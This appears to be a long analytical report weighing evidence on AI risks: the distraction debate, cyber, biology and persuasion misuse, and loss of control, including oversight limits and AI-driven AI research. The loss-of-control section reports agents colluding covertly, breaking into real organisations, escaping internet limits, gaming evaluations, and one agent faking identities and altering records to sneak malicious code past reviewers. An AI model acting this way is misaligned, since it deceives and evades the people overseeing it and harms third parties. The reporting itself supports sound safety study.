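Some critics think that warnings about a future catastrophe distract people from the harm that AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. In 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) "are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about their editorial. The editors wanted serious discussion of "actual risks", and action to contain them.

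Critics also distrust the companies that issue the warnings. A writer for The Wire Science asked why people who profit from AI were leading the calls to focus on existential risk. One answer was that it takes "far less sacrifice" to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm AI is already causing. This is a good reason to check companies' claims against independent evidence, but a warning can be true even if the company issuing it has a selfish motive.

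The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

One group in each experiment saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated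 all three.

If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, those who saw the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
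| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those tests would on average look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

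Six of the seven effects are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative, but only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Perceived impact did not fall in the larger third experiment, so the earlier drop is weak evidence of distraction.

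The warnings of catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants therefore did not stay undistracted simply because they ignored the headlines. Those in the third experiment still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that cites the study, goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" displacing concern about present ones. Five headlines in one survey cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and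 the participants came from an online panel that the researchers balanced only for gender and ideology.

The experiments also measured public concern, but part of the objection is about what governments do. Survey participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a minister who assigns twenty officials to bioweapons cannot also assign them to biased benefit decisions. Public concern may influence that choice but does not determine it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. A minister who wants votes therefore has some reason to talk about present harms, but civil servants may still spend most of their time on future ones.

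A proper test of the objection would compare staff, money and new laws before and after a government began to emphasize long-term danger. The official documents provide only hints. British officials mentioned bias first when describing AI's harms, but none of their three measures to reduce harm specifically addressed bias or job losses. This fits the objection, although officials described the measures as examples, and existing discrimination laws may already cover some biased decisions.

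China's binding rules deal mostly with content that AI services already produce, while its warnings about weapons and loss of control are in a voluntary framework. The binding rules would still worry critics of surveillance, because the 2023 rules on AI-generated media require users to verify their real names, which makes it easier for the authorities to find out who made a video.

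## The evidence on misuse: cyberattacks, biology and persuasion

The British and Chinese lists describe several ways AI could help criminals and propagandists, but they contain few measurements. Researchers can measure some of the steps by letting a model attack a practice network, giving novices a chatbot to use in a laboratory, or having a model debate people. None of these tests reproduces a crime, so their value depends partly on what the researchers left out.

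### The length of cyber tasks

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can finish on their own. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and a task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which AISI estimates that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 16 minutes.

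In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every *d* months, its length after *t* months is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In two years, a horizon of 16 minutes grows to about two hours at the older rate and to more than nine hours at the newer rate. Two models that AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

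Other measurements give similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that AI's offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Lyptus used METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect both results.

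The current length of the horizon is less certain than its growth. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell where it would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. Cheating, however, may inflate the scores by making a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut look like a better hacker than it is. AISI (2026) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

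### A simulated attack on a company

Hacking a network means stringing many tasks together, so tests of single tasks leave out much of what makes it hard. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

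The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. Better evidence comes from a second simulation, which includes industrial control systems. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

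Even mediocre defenders could make a large difference over 32 steps. If they had a 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that wins 60 per cent of undefended runs would then win only about 12 per cent. But if attempts cost little, an attacker could try 20 similar companies, and the chance of taking over at least one would exceed 90 per cent if the attempts were independent.

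Newer models are more capable, but it remains doubtful whether they can defeat strong defences. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the term comes from the company's own scheme for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI classed Astra as critical on 1 September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws and might endanger real systems, but that testers saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 per cent for evasion, compared with 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

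Criminals may be able to match the leading models' cyber capabilities within months by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the finding cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

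### Warnings and attacks outside the laboratory

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, they argued that AI makes it easier for less skilled attackers to mount attacks and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

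The agencies see far more attacks than academics do, which is a reason to take their forecast seriously. But they wrote the statement to get company leaders to spend more on security, and outsiders cannot check the forecast. CyberScoop, an American news site, noted that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources or methods for their conclusion.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Attackers were connecting AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that the models could plan a step, examine the result and try again. Some victims temporarily lost services, and others found that intruders had got into their systems.

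Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, IBTimes UK reported. He gave no breakdown, so the increase could have been from five reports over those six months to six in November, or from 500 to 600. Organisations may also have looked harder for signs of AI after the NCSC's warnings earlier in the month.

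The NCSC's own findings partly support people who think the threat is overstated. It said that the weaknesses attackers used were not new, and that the tools did not let them do anything ordinary attackers could not already do. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. If the NCSC is right, a company that installs security updates promptly has already dealt with much of the problem.

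The number of serious incidents also rose less than the laboratory results might suggest. In April 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate had held relatively steady since the previous October. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it more than doubled over that period. Greater ability therefore did not quickly lead to a rise in serious incidents, although Horne's figure predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September.

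In June, Horne warned that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across essential services, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Old equipment is often hard to update, so known flaws can remain for years. In November, the Cyprus Mail reported that the NCSC had told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on essential services within two years and had said China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out.

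### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some of its online services down on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed a cyberattack. Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence that personal data had been lost.

Three days later Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reports that he based this on the "speed and nature of the activity". The government did not name the tools, and investigators had not determined who was responsible (Associated Press, 2026).

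Speed is only indirect evidence of AI use, because hackers were automating attacks long before chatbots existed. Direct evidence is hard to get. Sophos, a company that sells security products, reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that in many incidents the victim's records show no sign of AI even when the attacker used it. Sophos could prove AI use in one case because it examined a device on which the attackers had left their development tools. It infers that AI-assisted attacks are more common than anyone can document. This is plausible, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to check.

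Proof that the attackers used AI would still leave open whether they needed it or whether it merely made the attack cheaper.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

That question of need matters even more in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested it in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a laboratory stand-in rather than a dangerous pathogen.

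The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the experiments, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

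Hong and colleagues then combined the results across tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI lowering the chance of completion, having no effect, or raising it substantially. At the upper end, a success rate of 6.6 per cent would rise to about 17 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

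Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, though few of them finished. This suggests AI helped people start and make progress. But the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful source. A video can show someone what healthy cells look like or how to handle a sample, which is hard to learn from text.

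The trial was also too small for a task this difficult. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect.

The trial is weaker still as evidence about later models. Most participants' work took place before August 2025, when the newest models in the trial came out, and more capable ones have followed. People may also have become better at using them. Participants had four hours of training before the trial, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and used models without the safety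 filters that block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Developers apply a different standard of proof when they assess their own models. OpenAI acted on Astra's cyber abilities because it could not rule out the critical level, a standard that requires much less evidence than showing that the danger exists. A developer applying that standard could not use the biology trial to clear a 2026 model, because the trial did not rule out a sizeable benefit even from 2025 models. The trial also does not show that a later model would help a novice make a weapon.

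One possible response is to filter training data, as the Chinese framework recommends for data on biological weapons. AISI tested filtering on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it effectively removed dangerous abilities while preserving others. But further training might undo this protection.

### Persuasion against expert humans

Experiments on persuasion are easier to run because researchers can measure opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI funded the experiments, and several of the researchers work there.

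In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The human opponents included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion and how much further AI moved it.

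| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 debaters who returned and spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

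AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This supports the British worry that people will believe false content, but the experiments did not measure any wider loss of trust.

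In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

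When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or speak to them repeatedly. The researchers do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

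Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. The participants were paid, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most voters would give a stranger's message. People may also trust a friend or a doctor more than the strangers in the experiment. The software stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed the human persuaders and widened AI's lead.

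### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because it covers both what models can do and what attackers are doing with them. Several organisations have tested the models, and the NCSC is receiving reports of attacks. The link between the test results and real attacks is the weakest part of the evidence, since nobody outside government can yet see how much AI contributed to a particular attack, such as the one on the Department for Work and Pensions.

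The evidence on persuasion comes second. Its experiments isolate cause and effect better than anything in the cyber evidence, because researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI or a human. But they show what happens when people agree to a conversation, while the harm governments fear depends on how many people AI reaches and whether the effects last until an election.

The evidence is weakest for biology, where it rests on nine successful participants in one trial of models that developers have since replaced. But biological misuse probably has the highest potential death toll, so a minister cannot simply fund protection according to the strength of the evidence.

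## The evidence on loss of human control

Unlike misuse, loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. The case for worrying about it combines three claims: AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions, their abilities are growing faster than people's ability to oversee them, and they are taking over the work of building AI. These claims are much more alarming together, because a system that acts outside its instructions is just a nuisance as long as people can switch it off.

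### Systems that act outside their instructions

In December 2025 AISI had seen only early signs of this, and only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI found increasing skills linked to autonomy but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

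The evidence changed between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents taking a cyber security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how they had communicated and worked together beforehand in an environment that was supposed to be secure. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

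OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July, during a routine test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

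One of those agents, built on an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code past human reviewers on a public software platform. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, a Turkish news report, describes how the agent studied real people's profiles, created false identities and sent messages asking for approval. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewers noticed and stopped it.

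The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that in September an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during a training task and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak.

| Incident | What staff were doing | Weakness in the set-up | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Cyber security test | Agents could reach the internet and one another | Break-in at Hugging Face |
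| Anthropic, from April | Cyber security tests | Misconfigured tests let models reach real targets | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious software on 15 systems |
| AISI, July | Cyber security test | None by mistake: AISI allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters | Deception aimed at real people; reviewers blocked malicious code |
| OpenAI, September | Training | An agent got round limits on internet access | Unauthorised access and a leak |

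In response to AISI's findings, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the test conditions did not reflect the models customers use. The objection is fair, since AISI had removed protections that ordinary users cannot remove. But it does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own premises, or to developers' internal use of their strongest models for months before public release.

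An agent that is told to break into a practice computer and breaks into a real one departs less from its instructions than an accounting program that starts hacking. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often office software would do such things. The false identities are harder to explain this way, because AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. If an agent had that chance of misbehaving each time, someone who gave it ten such tasks would see at least one bad run with a probability of:

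1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰ ≈ 57 per cent

A fault that looks rare in a single run would become routine for a company with thousands of agents. But the 8 per cent figure comes from one challenge, with several models and unusually loose conditions, so it is not a reliable estimate for agents in general.

Whether any of this was "loss of control" depends on the definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only scenarios with far more advanced systems. It proposed separating mere deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. In a March 2026 reply to a parliamentary question about how his department defines the term, Narayan wrote that models may behave in unintended ways, and that many experts take seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control. By that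 account, the summer's incidents could have led to loss of control but were not yet examples of it.

These incidents also meet only half of this reference's definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but people stopped them. House of Lords Library researchers told peers that the pathways to loss of control were theoretical and its likelihood uncertain, but the first step, an AI system acting outside human direction, has now happened. The companies and AISI published these incidents despite having strong reasons to play them down, which makes it very hard to argue that AI systems never act outside their instructions.

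### Oversight against capability

People stopped an agent in July 2026, but they might not be able to stop its successor. In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if nothing changes, AI may gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

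They were firmer about the present, writing that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of German press coverage.

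These statements differ in strength. Few technologies come with a full guarantee, and people fly in aircraft without one because engineers have measured how often the parts fail. AISI says nobody has comparable measurements for AI systems much more capable than today's. This gap in the evidence leaves open the possibility that existing techniques will work.

It is also hard to show that capability is growing faster than oversight. AISI can say that the length of cyber tasks a model completes doubles every few months, but there is no similar measure of how well people can supervise a model. The comparison therefore rests on judgement and a few revealing examples.

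One of them is AISI's own experience as a tester. Staff spent five months building a simulated company network intended as their hardest cyber test, and an OpenAI model solved it the first time the test was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a test takes months to build and a model solves it on first use, testers can report that the model is very capable but not where its limits are. The cheating that AISI found in all its cyber evaluations makes the results even harder to interpret.

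OpenAI has reported a similar problem, finding that its models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow, according to InfoCom. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, argued that people could lose control of even a system built to follow human intentions if it went far beyond what they can understand.

AI agents may produce more work than people can check before the work becomes too difficult for people to check. The fullest press account of AISI's letter, in the business magazine Inc. Russia, includes OpenAI's figures for how much agent work each of its researchers managed on an average day. At the start of 2026 it was equivalent to about half an eight-hour day, and by the time of the letter it was almost six full days. A researcher who did nothing but check agents would have had two hours for each hour of agent work in January, and about ten minutes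 by November. Checking work is usually quicker than doing it, so ten minutes may sometimes be enough. But de Zoete and Burnikell warned that developers will have to hand the checking to other AI systems once people cannot keep up, and that errors missed at this stage could affect the next generation of models.

Outsiders have even less evidence, because some of the strongest models may never reach the market. Officials could therefore learn late, or not at all, what those models can do. AISI depends on developers for access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

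Other evidence suggests that safety work can make progress when developers put effort into it. In 2025 AISI's testers found that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on almost any topic, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. They still got past the protections of every system they tested, and the improvement concerns misuse by people, not models pursuing goals of their own. Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September to work on safety, even though this set it back somewhat against competitors.

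AISI's claim is therefore plausible, and AISI is right to hedge it. AISI has seen more of these models than almost anyone outside the AI companies, but it has not shown a trend in oversight that could be plotted alongside the trend in capability.

### AI that does AI research

Oversight would fall behind much more quickly if AI sped up its own development. AISI's *Technical primer* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. In AI R&D automation, developers hand more and more research work to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the end point, in which the whole process runs without human intervention and each generation of AI builds the next.

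Automation is well under way, on the companies' own figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Agent work that each OpenAI researcher manages per day | About half a working day (start of 2026) | Almost six working days (late 2026) | OpenAI |

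Every row is self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. The company has a commercial interest in seeming advanced, but doing so also risks frightening regulators, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

"Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic has not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model. More than 90 per cent of its research already involves AI substantially, but that is a much looser measure than the 26 per cent and easy to confuse with it.

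None of these numbers measures the speed of progress. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of a fixed amount of research in no time at all and people do the rest at their usual pace. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI did 26 per cent of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90 per cent to make research ten times as fast, because the remaining human work would limit the pace. The formula ignores experiments that nobody would have run without AI, so the true gain could be larger. It could also be smaller, because agents take time to do their work and people take time to supervise them.

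Measures of output have a different weakness, which is that they don't account for quality. Anthropic's engineers merge roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and a typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated producing about four times as much work with AI. For this reason, Anthropic itself says such figures probably overstate the gain (Business Standard, *Recursive self-improvement explained*).

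In Anthropic's most striking demonstration, human researchers and AI agents worked on how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while AI agents, working for more than 800 hours in total, came close to solving the problem. However, people had chosen the problem, and choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

Independent researchers describe a similar level of automation. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They also found it unclear how much AI is speeding up research, because companies do not systematically report what they automate or how much computing power they give to AI-directed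 experiments. They warned that, even without any speed-up, someone who compromised a research agent could subtly influence future models, because the agent has an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code.

Low reliability may slow the next steps. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A commentator quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* put the limit on task length at under four hours for an 80 per cent success rate and under five minutes for 99 per cent. A project with 20 steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would succeed about 1 per cent of the time if nobody corrected the errors.

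Mowshowitz replies that people can make a model reliable at almost any task it can already do, provided that they can check the result. Much programming is easy to check because a test either passes or fails, but an experiment with a puzzling outcome is harder. De Zoete and Burnikell listed models' inability to interpret ambiguous results among the things that could slow progress, along with shortages of computing power and new training data.

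The largest disagreement is about whether the gains would feed on themselves. In a simple version of the argument, an improvement of size 1 helps AI to find a further improvement of size *r*, which leads to another of size *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the series adds up to a finite total:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If *r* is 1, the improvements continue without shrinking, and if it is above 1, each is larger than the last. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates that the present loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (*Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*). In the simple series, that means an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would add only 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the subject needs better data.

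His estimate is useful evidence against the view that an explosion is already under way. But it depends on the current strength of the feedback loop, which is changing. Anthropic's measure rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. If the strength of the feedback doubled every year, a loop that is now five to ten times too weak would reach the threshold in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Nobody has shown that it doubles every year, or that it grows at any steady rate.

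Other sceptics doubt that AI can improve itself without human help. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argued that such a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The same article describes an experiment in which an AI system tuned another model over four rounds, with modest gains. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, so a mild form of self-improvement is not new.

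The claim that AI is taking over research work is well supported, though mostly by evidence from the companies. The idea that this will lead to runaway progress is a forecast. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly conclude that progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that its effect on the speed of progress and on severe risk is less clear.

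### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which takes time. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI just as slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee their work.

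On this view, governments have time to learn from small failures before large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety doesn't depend on building a machine with perfect intentions, because people can control an AI system as they control other dangerous equipment, by limiting its access, monitoring it and installing fail-safes.

The events of 2026 weaken one part of this argument. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were still inside the company that made them and were not yet a product. AI developers also adopt AI faster than any other organisations, because they have the skills, need nobody's permission, and can use a new model on the day it finishes training. If the danger lies in AI that builds AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

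Another part of the argument holds up fairly well. The summer's failures were mostly ordinary security failures, in which agents had too much access and containment was too weak. Stronger containment and closer monitoring would have prevented or shortened several of them, and human reviewers stopped the malicious code in AISI's test. But these measures work only if they are applied, and some of the best-informed developers in the world had not applied them. OpenAI had another incident two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

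It is still uncertain whether fail-safes designed by people will contain systems more capable than those people. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this, because current models are not that capable.

### What experts forecast

Experts disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In a 2025 survey, all but two of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and 20 of them called it a severe and urgent risk (Semafor, *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI*, 2026). An expert who gave the outcome a 2 per cent chance might reasonably have agreed that it could happen.

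People were more divided about what will happen. In interviews reported by the newsletter The Attack Surface, 21 people clearly addressed whether current trends would continue until AI can match the labour of human AI researchers, and 12 thought they would. The interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed over whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process and how soon.

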